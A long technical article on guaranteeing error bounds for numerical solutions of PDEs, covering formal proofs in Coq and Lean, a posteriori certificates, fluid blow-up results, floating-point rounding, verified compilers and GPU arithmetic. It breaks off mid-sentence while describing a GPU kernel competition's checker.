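To connect this mathematics to the C code, Boldo and colleagues wrote comments in the program stating what each part should compute. Frama-C turned the commented program into 149 theorems. If all of them are true, the program meets its specification. Automatic provers proved 117, mostly about array accesses and overflow. One was Gappa, which bounds rounding errors and can generate a proof for Coq to check. The other 32 theorems required handwritten Coq proofs. The convergence proof has 5,275 lines, and the proofs about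 rounding and run-time errors have 13,175.

### What the proof assumes about the string

The exact solution must exist and stay close to its Taylor polynomials of degrees 3 and 4 along the whole string for the whole run. Two constants, C₃ and C₄, specify how close. The program's comments state these assumptions as axioms. Another axiom, about a family of functions called Jacobi polynomials, supports the claim that no effect of a rounding error is negative. Boldo and colleagues say that later work dealt with the existence and smoothness of the solution, which leaves the Jacobi axiom as the only one specific to the project.

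The smoothness assumption is easy to check for this equation. D'Alembert's formula gives the solution explicitly, so an engineer can work out C₃ and C₄ from the string's starting shape. But the theorem does not apply to some ordinary cases, such as a plucked guitar string, which starts with a corner under the finger and has no second derivative there.

### The constant behind "second order"

Textbooks and software manuals usually give only the order of a method. "Second order" means that, for some constant C, the error is at most Ch² once the grid spacing h is small enough. A safety certificate cannot use this bound as a premise, because C is not given and could be 1 or a billion.

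In the rod example, C depends on the fourth derivative of the exact temperature. If heaters and coolers alternate along the rod so that the exact temperature is 50 sin(10πx), the temperature stays within the same range as before, but its fourth derivative is 10,000 times larger. The method is still second-order, but guaranteeing an error of about half a degree now takes 1,000 intervals instead of 10.

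For the rod, we can compute the missing number from the known heating, because differentiating −u″ = f twice gives the fourth derivative of u. For most PDEs this doesn't work, and C depends on derivatives of the unknown solution.

Boldo and colleagues could recover their constant because Coq extracted it automatically from the convergence proof. For a string of length ℓ and a run of duration T, it is

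C_e = 2μT√ℓ (C′/√2 + μ(T + 1)C″),

with

- μ = √2/√(2ξ − ξ²),
- C′ = max(1, C₃ + c²C₄ + 1),
- C″ = max(C′, 2(1 + c²)C₄).

Their test case is a string of length 1 with c = 1, which starts at rest with a smooth hump of height 1 over a quarter of its length. For this hump, C₃ = 5120√2 and C₄ = 409,600/3. If the run lasts one time unit and ξ = 1/2, C_e comes to about 6.2 million. The guarantees with Δt = Δx/2 are then:

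| Cells | Starting hump | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A quarter of the string | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | An eighth of the string | 123 |
| 10,000 | A quarter of the string | 0.077 |

The string never moves further than 1 from rest, so an error bound of 7.7 is useless. Halving the width of the hump makes the fourth derivatives, and therefore the error bound, 16 times larger.

Even 0.077 may not be enough, because the theorem bounds the root mean square of the error along the string, while a safety limit usually applies to every point. The theorem does not rule out all the error being at one grid point, where with 10,000 cells it could be 100 times larger, or 7.7 again. A certificate for a limit on the displacement would need either about 180,000 cells to reduce this possible error to 0.1, or a theorem that bounds the error at each point. It would also need a bound on the string's displacement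 between grid points.

In the tests by Boldo and colleagues, the program's actual error was about a million times smaller than the guarantee. Their best guarantee on any grid was about 0.02, though they had not tried to tune the constants. An engineer who knows this may well trust the program, but a proof can rely only on the guarantee.

### How far formalisation has come

Engineers often use finite elements instead of a regular grid because finite elements fit curved shapes better. The method divides the object into small cells, such as triangles or tetrahedra, and approximates the solution with a polynomial on each cell. In *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements*, Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2025) proved that the values at the chosen nodes determine this polynomial uniquely, for any dimension and any degree. On a triangle, for example, the values at the three corners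 determine a linear function, while a quadratic also needs the values at the midpoints of the sides. The paper describes this work as a first step towards verifying the whole method. It does not cover how closely the polynomials approximate a solution, so there is not yet an error bound that a certificate could use.

Finite-volume methods store the average of a quantity in each cell and compute how much of it crosses each face. VSCL, a Lean library by Fountoulakis and colleagues, formalises results from the first four chapters of a standard textbook on these methods. The results include convergence, accuracy and stability under stated assumptions, and a proof that convergence requires the CFL condition. The chapter on the methods themselves covers only linear equations.

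Progress has been faster on the equations than on the programs that solve them. *Formalization of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser Theory in Lean* (2026), by Armstrong and Kempe, covers a classic theory of how regular solutions must be for elliptic equations, which describe steady states such as the rod's. The paper quotes a 2025 judgement that formalising non-trivial results about solutions of PDEs was not yet possible, and credits language models with changing that. *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (2026) proves that a general class of linear elliptic problems with prescribed boundary values has solutions. Regularity up to the boundary, which an error bound for a whole object would typically need, is still to come.

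Wang (2026), in *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean*, treats the flow of a viscous fluid in any bounded region of the plane, with the fluid at rest along the edge. The solutions are weak, meaning that they satisfy the equations on average against smooth test functions and need not have every derivative. Wang proved that a solution exists for all time from any starting flow of finite energy, and that

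‖u(t)‖² + 2∫₀ᵗ‖∇u(s)‖² ds ≤ ‖u₀‖².

The first term is twice the kinetic energy (at unit density), and the integral accounts for the energy lost to friction. So this solution's kinetic energy never exceeds its starting value, which could itself be a useful premise.

The proof builds a sequence of finite-dimensional approximations, much as a simulation would, and then selects a subsequence that converges. The theorem does not bound the distance between the solution and any particular approximation, so it does not show how accurate a simulation is.

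Some fluid problems have solutions that are not smooth enough for an a priori bound. Wang's list of PDE theorems now in Lean includes OpenAI's proof that three-dimensional Navier–Stokes flows can break down in finite time under an outside force. A bound based on derivatives fails for such a flow no later than the breakdown, so anyone who assumes a flow is smooth has to justify that assumption for that particular flow.

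### BEACONS and neural solvers

A neural network can also approximate the solution of a PDE, and Gorard, Hakim and Juno (2026) set out to prove error bounds for such networks in *BEACONS*. In their experiments, an ordinary solver simulates a system, then a network trains on roughly the first third of the run and predicts the rest.

Ordinary tests give little information about a network's error at times outside the training data. BEACONS, by Gorard and colleagues, therefore works out in advance how smooth the solution will be. For an equation u_t + f(u)_x = 0, each starting value travels along a straight line at speed f′(u), and the solution stays smooth until two lines meet. For Burgers' equation, where f(u) = u²/2, a starting shape whose steepest downward slope is −2 develops a jump at time 1/2. While the solution has n continuous derivatives, a network with one hidden layer of N neurons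 can approximate it with an error of order N^(−n/d), where d is the total number of space and time dimensions. This estimate fails near a jump, so BEACONS composes several networks. If the outer function changes by at most L times the change in its input, the total error is at most e_f + L e_g, where e_f and e_g are the errors of the outer and inner networks.

The first test moves a step from 1 to 0 along a line. The system proved an error of at most 0.904 for a six-layer network and 0.707 for an eight-layer one, and the largest errors observed were 0.782 and 0.633. These bounds are too wide for a safety claim, because the exact solution is always 0 or 1 and a program that always answered 0.5 would have a guaranteed error of only 0.5. BEACONS did track the solution much better than ordinary networks of the same size, but this was observed in the test rather than proved.

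The theorem guarantees that a good network exists, with an unstated constant in front of N^(−n/d), but not that training will find it. The paper's guarantee for training applies in the limit of unlimited training and data, whereas the experiments stopped after at most 50 passes through the data. The proofs are programs in the language Racket that rewrite formulas step by step, so anyone who relies on them has to trust that rewriting system.

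### How to display an unproved premise

BEACONS separates the claim that the network reproduces the solver's output from the claim that this output is right. For simple equations, Gorard and colleagues also verified properties of the solver. For the Euler equations of gas flow they had no verified solver, so they explicitly assumed the solver was correct when proving the network's bounds. Although the proof of the bound for gas density in a standard shock-tube test took 98,532 steps, compared with 99 for the moving step, it still depends on that assumption.

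Stating the assumption openly is good practice, but "the solver is correct" is too vague for a certificate. If it means that the output equals the exact solution, it is almost always false because of discretisation error, and a theorem with a false premise guarantees nothing. The premise needs a number:

The solver's density is assumed to be within δ of the exact density at every grid point and time step. The network's density is proved to be within ε of the solver's at the same points so, under that assumption, it is within δ + ε of the exact density there.

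A safety margin has to cover δ as well as ε, and somebody still has to find δ, even for the solvers that Gorard and colleagues verified. They say their proofs show agreement with the exact solution "in the appropriate limit", which gives no δ for a grid of 1,024 cells.

The assumption belongs in the theorem statement, where readers will see it, because an axiom elsewhere in the file is easier to miss. *A Large Gap between Galerkin Errors with and without Mesh-Uniform Regularity* (2026) follows this practice. Its appendix gives the Lean theorem that collects the theoretical results and names the only premise, an estimate that must hold uniformly for all meshes.

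Proofs written by AI need the same care. *MathCoPilot* (2026) reports that language models wrote Lean proofs of two results from numerical PDE analysis, one of them an error estimate for a finite-element method. The paper describes these proofs as Lean certificates but not "end-to-end formalizations", and says that success depended on choosing where the formal part should begin. Anyone who receives such a proof therefore has to read the part that was not formalized.

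An engineer whose premise includes a δ needs an error bound only for the run that the plan uses, not a theorem about every possible run. The computed solution can help provide that bound.

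## Bounding the error of a PDE solution after it is computed

An a posteriori bound limits the error of one particular numerical solution. To get it, we put the numerical solution into the equation and calculate the difference between the two sides, called the residual. A program can compute the residual and bound it with interval arithmetic because, unlike the error, it does not involve the unknown exact solution.

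A small residual does not guarantee a small error. At x = 0.001, the two sides of x² = −0.000001 differ by only two millionths, but no real number satisfies this equation. A proof must therefore also show that an exact solution exists and bound how large an error a given residual can produce, and a test based on Newton's method can do both.

### Enclosing the square root of two

Suppose a program returns 1.414 as a solution of x² = 2. If F(x) = x² − 2, the residual is F(1.414) = −0.000604. Newton's method divides the residual by the slope of F at 1.414, 2 × 1.414 = 2.828, and subtracts the result, which raises the estimate by about 0.0002136.

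The correction only estimates the error, because the slope changes as x changes. To get a proof, consider the map

T(x) = x − F(x)/2.828.

It leaves x unchanged exactly when F(x) = 0, so a fixed point of T is a root of F. We choose a radius of 0.00022 and check two things for all x within that distance of 1.414:

- T pulls points together. Its slope is 1 − 2x/2.828, which is at most 0.00022/1.414 ≈ 0.000156 in size, so T shrinks the distance between any two points more than 6,000-fold.
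- T keeps every point in the interval. It moves 1.414 by 0.0002136, and it sends every other point to within 0.000156 × 0.00022 of the same place. The sum is still about 0.0002136, which is less than 0.00022.

If we apply T repeatedly, the results stay in the interval and converge to a fixed point. There cannot be a second fixed point in the interval, because T would bring the two closer together, and fixed points don't move. So exactly one root lies between 1.41378 and 1.41422. The root is about 1.414214.

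Hénot and Takayasu give the test for any smooth map F on a complete normed space. Let x̄ be the approximate solution and A an approximate inverse of the derivative DF(x̄). We need numbers Y and Z with

‖A F(x̄)‖ ≤ Y, and ‖I − A DF(x)‖ ≤ Z for every x within R of x̄.

If Z < 1 and A sends only zero to zero, then for any r with Y/(1 − Z) ≤ r ≤ R, exactly one solution lies within distance r of x̄.

Only the bounds Y and Z need interval arithmetic. Any program can supply x̄ and A, because a poor choice can only make the test fail. For a resting point of a system with three variables, Hénot and Takayasu used a standard Newton routine and Julia's built-in matrix inverse, and the test gave a radius of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

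As with the Picard test, a failure does not prove that there is no solution. The test fails for x² = −0.000001 at 0.001, as it should, because that equation has no real solution. But it also fails for x² = 2 if the guess is 1, although the root is only 0.41 away. Here Y is 0.5 and Z equals R, and no R below 1 satisfies 0.5/(1 − R) ≤ R.

### When the unknown is a function

The solution of a differential equation is a function, which takes infinitely many numbers to describe. These numbers, called modes, can be the coefficients of a power series. The computer stores only finitely many modes, such as the first few coefficients, so the proof must also cover the rest, called the tail.

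Wang, Mischaikow and Gameiro (2026), in *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method*, proved a version of the test in Lean. One of their examples extends the square root to a function. The unknown is x(t) with

x(t)² = 1/3 + t,

and the approximation keeps three coefficients:

x̄(t) = 0.5774 + 0.8660t − 0.6495t².

To measure distances between functions, Wang and colleagues add up the sizes of the coefficients, each multiplied by a power of 1/4:

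‖a‖ = |a₀| + |a₁|/4 + |a₂|/16 + …

Unlike the root mean square used for the vibrating string, this norm bounds the function's value at every t between −1/4 and 1/4.

Squaring x̄ produces the terms −1.125t³ and 0.422t⁴, which x̄ itself has no coefficients to cancel. They make up almost the whole residual. The approximate inverse A also has to act on every mode. On the three stored modes it is a 3 × 3 matrix, and on each mode in the tail it simply divides by 2 × 0.5774. This ignores the effect of the other two coefficients on the tail, so the proof needs a bound on what A leaves out. The test therefore splits Z into three parts and requires

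Z₂r² − (1 − Z₀ − Z₁)r + Y₀ < 0.

| Bound | What it limits | √2 with the guess 1.414 | √(1/3 + t) with three coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y₀ | The Newton correction | 0.0002136 | 0.017 |
| Z₀ | The error in inverting the stored matrix | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Z₁ | The part of the derivative that the approximation omits | 0 | 0.45 |
| Z₂ | How quickly the derivative changes away from the guess | 0.71 | 2.7 |
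| r | The radius that passes | 0.00022 | 0.0996 |

With the radius that Wang and colleagues chose, the left side is about −0.011, so the test passes. The exact square root lies within 0.0996 of the polynomial for every t from −1/4 to 1/4. The largest actual difference is about 0.032, at t = −1/4.

The certificate consists of a finite list of rational numbers and proofs that they satisfy the bounds. Another theorem shows that the exact coefficients describe a function that solves the original equation. Wang and colleagues also certified solutions of two ODE problems, including the Lorenz system. None of their examples is a PDE, although the central theorem would apply to PDEs.

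Inverting a derivative shrinks the tail. Differentiating a power series multiplies the n-th coefficient by n, so the inverse divides by n. In the ODE examples, Z₁ is at most a constant divided by N + 1, where N is the highest stored power, so storing more modes makes it smaller. The effect is stronger for a PDE such as the steady heat equation, where two derivatives multiply the wave sin(nπx) by (nπ)². If the computer stores the first ten waves, the inverse shrinks everything in the tail by a factor of at least 1,194.

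### Guaranteed bounds for finite elements

Many engineering problems, such as steady heat flow or the small deformation of a loaded structure, involve linear elliptic equations. These equations allow a simpler a posteriori bound, which William Prager and John Synge published for elasticity in 1947. It needs no approximate inverse and contains no unknown constant.

Take the metre-long rod again, with −u″ = f and both ends at 0 °C. The bound uses two functions:

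- v is a computed temperature, which must be continuous and zero at both ends.
- σ is a computed slope, which must satisfy −σ′ = f exactly. Physically, this means that the heat flowing out of any piece of the rod equals the heat supplied to it.

The exact solution u meets both requirements, with σ = u′. For the approximations, Prager and Synge's identity is

‖u′ − v′‖² + ‖u′ − σ‖² = ‖v′ − σ‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the root mean square along the rod. This is Pythagoras's theorem for functions. If we integrate the product (u′ − v′)(u′ − σ) by parts, the result is zero, because u − v vanishes at both ends and u′ − σ is constant. Both terms on the left are positive or zero, so

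‖u′ − v′‖ ≤ ‖v′ − σ‖.

The right side contains only computed functions, and the left side is the error in the energy norm, which measures errors in the temperature's slope rather than its value.

Suppose f = 400, so that the exact temperature is 200x(1 − x) and peaks at 50 °C. A finite-element program with ten equal cells and linear functions gives the exact temperatures at the grid points, joined by straight lines. Every valid σ has the form c − 400x. The exact value of c is 200, but suppose the program uses 203. The actual error is 11.55 °C per metre, and the guaranteed bound is 11.93, which is still valid but slightly larger than it would be with the exact c.

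If a function is zero at both ends of the rod, its value anywhere is at most half the root mean square of its slope. So the temperature error is at most 6 °C at every point. The largest actual error is 0.5 °C, so this simple conversion from slope to temperature overestimates it by a factor of twelve.

Finding σ is harder in two or three dimensions. The heat flow from an ordinary finite-element solution usually jumps from one cell to the next, so it does not balance the supplied heat. The program can repair this by solving a small problem on the cells around each grid point and adding the corrections together. The result, called an equilibrated flux, has no such jumps and balances exactly in every cell. The small problems are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel. If f is too complicated for an exact balance, the bound needs an extra term for the mismatch.

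The functions v and σ would make a good certificate. A checker would have to confirm the boundary values and the balance, then bound one integral. The bound also covers the error from an equation solver that stopped too early. The checker would still need interval arithmetic to bound the rounding errors in the integral.

### The loss of the Sleipner A platform

On August 23, 1991, the concrete base of the Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A sank in a fjord near Stavanger. Engineers were lowering it in the water to prepare for attaching the deck. A wall cracked in one of the triangular spaces between its round cells, and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it.

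The designers had calculated the forces in these walls using finite elements, with cells that were too coarse and badly shaped near the joints. According to the figure usually quoted from the investigation, the analysis underestimated the shear force by 47%, which would make the true force almost twice the computed one. A finer analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, and the base had failed at about 65. The steel reinforcement was also poorly anchored at the critical point, so discretisation error was not the only cause.

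A guaranteed bound on the shear force would have had to include its true value. If the formula for the wall's strength was right, no valid proof could then have shown that the wall was strong enough, and the designers would have seen the proof fail instead of getting a reassuring number.

An energy-norm bound for the whole structure might not have exposed the problem, because it limits the total error over all the concrete, and one overloaded wall could account for a small share of that total. To bound the error in a force at a particular place, engineers can solve a second problem, called the dual problem, whose load is chosen to pick out that force. The error in the force is at most the energy-norm error of the original solution multiplied by that of the dual solution. Both factors have guaranteed bounds, and their product is often much smaller than either factor alone would suggest.

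### Proving that a fluid flow breaks down

The most ambitious uses of these methods concern the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning some quantity, such as the rate of rotation, becomes infinite in finite time. A direct simulation cannot settle this because it would need ever finer grids as blow-up approached.

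Thomas Hou of Caltech and Jiajie Chen of New York University proved in 2022 that a singularity can form in a fluid inside a cylinder with a solid wall. Caltech's *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations* calls this the solution to a longstanding open problem. Their proof uses a nearly self-similar flow. A self-similar flow's later shape is a rescaled copy of its earlier shape, so mathematicians can zoom in at the right rate instead of looking at the singularity itself (Quanta Magazine, 2022).

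The equation x′ = x² is a one-variable example. The solution x = 1/(T − t) becomes infinite at time T, but the product (T − t)x is always 1. Rescaling turns the blow-up into a steady state, which a computer can approximate with numbers of ordinary size.

Chen and Hou computed an approximate steady profile and then had to prove that an exact solution stays close to it. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes their proof as combining analytic stability estimates with rigorous numerical verification. The theorem applies to a fluid bounded by a solid wall, so it does not cover a fluid that fills all of space.

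The stability argument resembles the test for the square root. Let E be the size of the deviation from the profile. In simplified form, the estimates show that

E′ ≤ −dE + cE² + ε,

where ε comes from the residual, d is the rate at which the flow damps small deviations, and c limits the nonlinear effects. If the right side is negative at some value of E, a deviation that starts below this value can never grow past it. With d = 0.1, c = 1 and ε = 0.001, for example, the right side is −0.0006 at E = 0.02, so the deviation stays below 0.02. With d = 0.05 and the same residual, no value of E works. The condition is the same quadratic inequality as before, with the damping in the place of 1 − Z₀ − Z₁.

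### A profile proposed by a neural network

In September 2026, a team from Caltech and Berkeley looked for a blow-up of the Euler equations in a domain without a wall. *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, 2026) describes a flow around an axis. The flow's size shrinks like (T − t)^(1/2), its rate of rotation grows like 1/(T − t), and its centre may drift along the axis.

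They found the profile with a physics-informed neural network, a network trained to make the residual small at sample points. A standard training method stalled at a mean squared residual of about 10⁻⁴, and more elaborate methods reduced it to about 10⁻¹⁰. They then replaced the network with a spline, a function made of polynomial pieces, because a program can differentiate polynomials exactly.

Arb, a library for interval arithmetic, bounds the spline's residual. In the equation for the rotation, the residual is at most 0.0037 over the whole computational domain and at most 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ near the point on which the stability analysis centres. For the network, the team had only sampled the residual at 100 million random points. The largest value there was 0.0036, but unlike the spline's bound, this doesn't rule out larger values between the points.

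In this work, Lean checks algebraic steps in the derivations and uses a library called TorchLean to replay numerical certificates that Julia programs generate with Arb. The network and the training method are outside the trusted base.

The proof of blow-up is unfinished because nobody has proved that the profile is stable. The team has bounded the residual but not the other quantities in the inequality, so there may be no exact solution near the profile. *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues, 2026) reduces the missing stability proof to a large but finite list of explicit estimates. If a computer can certify all of them with enough margin, blow-up follows.

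It is uncertain whether the margins will be large enough. The numerical results indicate damping in most of the domain. The difficulty is around two points where the rescaled flow is stationary and does not carry disturbances away. Duruisseaux and colleagues expect that some estimates may need sharpening. Mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the profile promising but warned that a rigorous proof of its stability may take enormous computational and theoretical effort.

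Settling whether such flows can blow up no longer depends on this profile. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the flows can blow up, with heavy use of AI and a formal proof in Lean, as Tao reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Whether a smooth solution exists

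Two proofs from 2026 show that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, the usual model of air and water flow, can lose the smoothness that an a priori bound assumes.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed in finite time, although its kinetic energy stays bounded. A smooth force that acts only in a bounded region drives the flow, as *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) explains. The construction starts from a leading-order flow and corrects it to every order. None of the ten sections in OpenAI's paper is devoted to numerical computation, so the proof appears to rest on analysis. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that the Lean version of the proof does not guarantee the prose version.

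*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proves that the force in this construction cannot vanish near the singular point and cannot be real-analytic there, which means that convergent power series cannot describe it. An engineer who models a fan with such a series would therefore not reproduce this breakdown, but other constructions might behave differently.

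Alpöge and Buckmaster then proved blow-up with no outside force, and their proof does depend on numerical computation. According to Tao, they numerically built an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then used rigorous perturbation theory to obtain an exact one. This proof also has a Lean version. The general approach uses interval arithmetic to turn accurate numerical profiles into proofs. Buckmaster had described it in July, in a talk abstract quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026).

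Each result proves that at least one flow breaks down, so a certificate cannot rely on a general theorem that every smooth flow stays smooth. Neither result implies that ordinary flows break down.

Weak solutions, which satisfy the equations only on average, do not avoid the problem. Wang mentions a separate Lean proof, by Uda, that such solutions exist for all time for three-dimensional flows without an outside force. But Hou, Wang and Yang (2025) gave a computer-assisted proof that these solutions are not always unique, in *Nonuniqueness of Leray–Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier–Stokes Equation*. They constructed one solution and found an unstable disturbance that leads to a second. If two solutions share a starting state, an error bound for one does not cover the other.

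A successful a posteriori test can remove the assumption for the case tested. As with the test for x² = 2, which did not require assuming that a root exists, the test for a flow over a fixed period need not require assuming a smooth solution. If the test passes in a norm that controls enough derivatives, it proves that a smooth solution exists for that period and lies within the computed radius. By standard theory, every weak solution satisfying the usual energy inequality then agrees with it, so there is only one flow to bound.

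Prager and Synge's identity assumes that an exact solution exists. This is a mild assumption for linear elliptic problems, since general theorems such as the one in *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* guarantee a solution. For a nonlinear flow in three dimensions, the existence proof has to come from the test itself.

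## Rounding, compilers and the trusted code

The theorems behind an error bound are about real numbers, but a computer calculates with finitely many digits, and a compiler chooses the machine instructions. A certificate must either cover the arithmetic and the compiler or leave them in the trusted base.

### The standard rounding model

Most numerical programs use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Double precision, the usual format, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The standard model describes what rounding does to a single operation:

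computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

The limit u, called the unit roundoff, is 2⁻⁵³ (about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶) in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in single precision. The exact δ of each operation is unknown, but a proof needs only the limit.

The model does not hold in three cases:

- **Underflow.** The exact result is too close to zero for the format. The product of 10⁻²⁰⁰ and 10⁻²⁰⁰ is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which double precision rounds to zero, so δ is −1.
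- **Overflow.** The exact result is too large. The product of 10²⁰⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ comes out as infinity.
- **Not a number (NaN).** The operation has no meaningful result, as with infinity minus infinity.

NaN is a particular hazard in safety checks because any test of whether it is larger or smaller than another number returns false. A program that rejects a heating plan if the computed peak is above 65 °C will accept a plan whose computed peak is NaN. A program that accepts a plan only if the peak is at most 65 °C will reject that plan.

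Even when the model holds, the order of operations can change the answer completely. In double precision,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

Near 10¹⁶, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 back to 10¹⁶. The relative error of that step is 10⁻¹⁶, within the model's limit. Subtracting 10¹⁶ then gives 0 instead of 1, an error as large as the correct answer.

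The model also gives a bound that holds for every order of addition. When a program adds n numbers, each goes through at most n − 1 additions and so picks up at most n − 1 factors of the form 1 + δ. The total error is therefore at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For the three numbers above, this bound is about 4.4, which is correct but too large to determine whether the answer is 0 or 1.

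### How tools prove rounding bounds

One step of the simplest solver for the cooling tank computes y − 0.05y. The computer rounds when it stores 0.05, when it multiplies and when it subtracts. If the relative errors are δ₀, δ₁ and δ₂, the computed value is

(y − 0.05y(1 + δ₀)(1 + δ₁))(1 + δ₂).

Multiplying this out and subtracting the exact value, 0.95y, leaves

0.95y δ₂ − 0.05y(δ₀ + δ₁) + products of two or more δs.

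For y between 0 and 10, the terms with a single δ add up to at most 10.5u, about 1.17 × 10⁻¹⁵. The products are below 10⁻³⁰.

FPTaylor, a tool for bounding rounding errors, automates this calculation. It expands the formula in the δs, searches for the largest values their coefficients can take over the input range, and bounds the products of the δs separately. It can also produce a proof for HOL Light to check. Gappa, which helped to verify the vibrating-string program, instead computes an interval for every intermediate value and for its error. Daisy works in a similar way and records the ranges and errors in a certificate. FloVer, a separate checker proved correct in both Rocq and HOL4, then tests every entry.

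All of these tools need a precise definition of rounding. Flocq, a Rocq library, supplies one that fits many number formats. To round x, we find the exponent e for which |x| lies between 2^(e−1) and 2^e. A function φ gives the spacing of the format's numbers at that size, 2^φ(e), and rounding picks the nearest multiple of the spacing. For double precision,

φ(e) = max(e − 53, −1074).

The number 0.05 lies between 2⁻⁵ and 2⁻⁴, where neighboring floating-point numbers are 2⁻⁵⁷ apart. The stored value is off by at most half of that, about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The −1074 accounts for underflow, because the spacing never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴.

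Such tools work best on formulas without loops, but a simulation repeats the same formula many times, so someone must prove how errors carry over from one step to the next. For the tank, each step multiplies the earlier error by 0.95 and adds at most 1.17 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the total stays below 1.17 × 10⁻¹⁵/0.05, or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ °C, even after ten thousand steps. Rounding hardly matters here, since the discretisation error after 20 one-hour steps was 0.094 °C. In half precision, a 16-bit format common on graphics processors, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the same calculation gives a limit of 0.10 °C, so rounding could matter as much as the step length.

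### FloatLib

*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) uses Flocq's definition in a Lean library whose arithmetic is also executable. It proves that rounding moves any real number by at most half the spacing between neighboring floating-point numbers. The bound u on relative error holds only above the underflow range.

Another theorem connects this mathematics to the program by showing that the computed sum is the exact sum rounded once, provided the inputs and the result are finite. This condition is necessary because the program can overflow, whereas the mathematical grid has no largest number.

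The library has several fast versions of each operation, and each fast version has a proof that it returns the same result as a slow reference version on every input. For some wide formats, division works like a small certificate. A fast routine computes a candidate quotient q and remainder r for n divided by d, and the program checks that qd + r = n and r < d. For 17 divided by 5, q = 3 and r = 2 pass the check. If the check fails, the program uses a slower routine that has its own proof.

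FloatLib's results did not differ from an independent reference in over 102 million test evaluations. However, the proofs do not establish correct rounding in its optional binary routines for functions such as the exponential, so a certificate that uses one of these routines needs a separate enclosure. The proofs also cover Lean functions rather than machine instructions, so running the library still requires trusting Lean's compiler and runtime.

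Until August 2026, Lean's logic contained no description of Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, so nobody could prove anything about them without extra assumptions. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes the model that changed this. Lean's kernel can now prove that 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 in double precision. Compiled programs still use the processor's arithmetic. Lean's developers tested the model against that arithmetic but did not prove that the two agree.

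### From source code to the executable

A proof about a C program applies to its source code, but the processor runs machine code. An ordinary compiler may have bugs, and with some settings it may regroup a sum or merge two operations into one.

CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. Its theorem applies whenever compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, such as reading beyond the end of an array. In that case, the assembly code does only what the definition of the C language allows for that program. CompCert uses Flocq to define floating-point operations, so a rounding proof based on Flocq uses the same definitions. An engineer can then argue in three steps:

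1. The source program returns a value within ε of the exact solution.
2. The assembly code returns the same value as the source program.
3. So the assembly code returns a value within ε of the exact solution.

The proof ends at assembly language, so the assembler, the linker and the processor must still be trusted. CakeML, a compiler for an ML-family language, is proved correct in HOL4 down to machine code. FloVer's developers used CakeML to compile their checker into a verified executable.

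A verified compiler matters for the checker and for software that runs on the real system, such as a controller that works out whether a car still has room to brake. A solver that only writes records for the checker can use any compiler, because the checker will reject a record that a compiler bug has spoiled.

### What GPUs and fused operations change

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are attractive for large simulations because they run thousands of calculations at once, but they also make it harder to determine exactly which arithmetic a program performs.

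Many processors have a fused multiply-add, which computes ax + b with one rounding instead of two. George, Adkisson and Anandkumar give an example in a 24-bit format with 16 significant binary digits, where a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1. The exact product ax is 1 − 2⁻¹⁸. Separate operations round this to 1 and return 0, while the fused operation returns the exact answer, −2⁻¹⁸. The fused result is better here, but a program that branches on whether ax + b is negative will take different branches in the two versions, so a proof about one version does not automatically apply to the other.

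Some GPU settings replace very small results with zero to save time. Under normal rules, x − y is zero only if x and y are equal, so a program can safely divide by x − y after checking that they differ. With this setting, x − y can become zero even when x and y differ, so the check passes and the program divides by zero.

GPUs also split long sums between threads and may combine the parts in a different order on each run. The sum of 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ could be 0 on one run and 1 on the next. A proof can use a bound that holds for every order, but that bound may be very wide. For a million numbers in single precision, it is about 6% of the sum of their absolute values. If the program always adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, each number goes through only 20 additions, and the bound falls to about 0.00012%. Anyone who uses the tighter bound must state the assumption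 about the order and have reason to believe the GPU follows it.

Fountoulakis and colleagues note that the manufacturer's documentation may not fully specify the internal arithmetic of specialised hardware units. They mention work that uses SMT solvers to model NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices.

### Five fast kernels that failed

Fountoulakis and colleagues audited GPU kernels from the competition. These are small programs that run on a GPU and are unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel. The task was QR factorisation, a standard step in solving linear equations, which splits a matrix A into an orthogonal factor Q and a factor R with only zeros below its diagonal. The winner ran 107 times faster than the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's own routine. The fifth-place participant, who was new to QR, described running nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in fifteen days.

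The competition's checker does not compare the output with a known answer. For a matrix with n rows, it requires every value to be finite and

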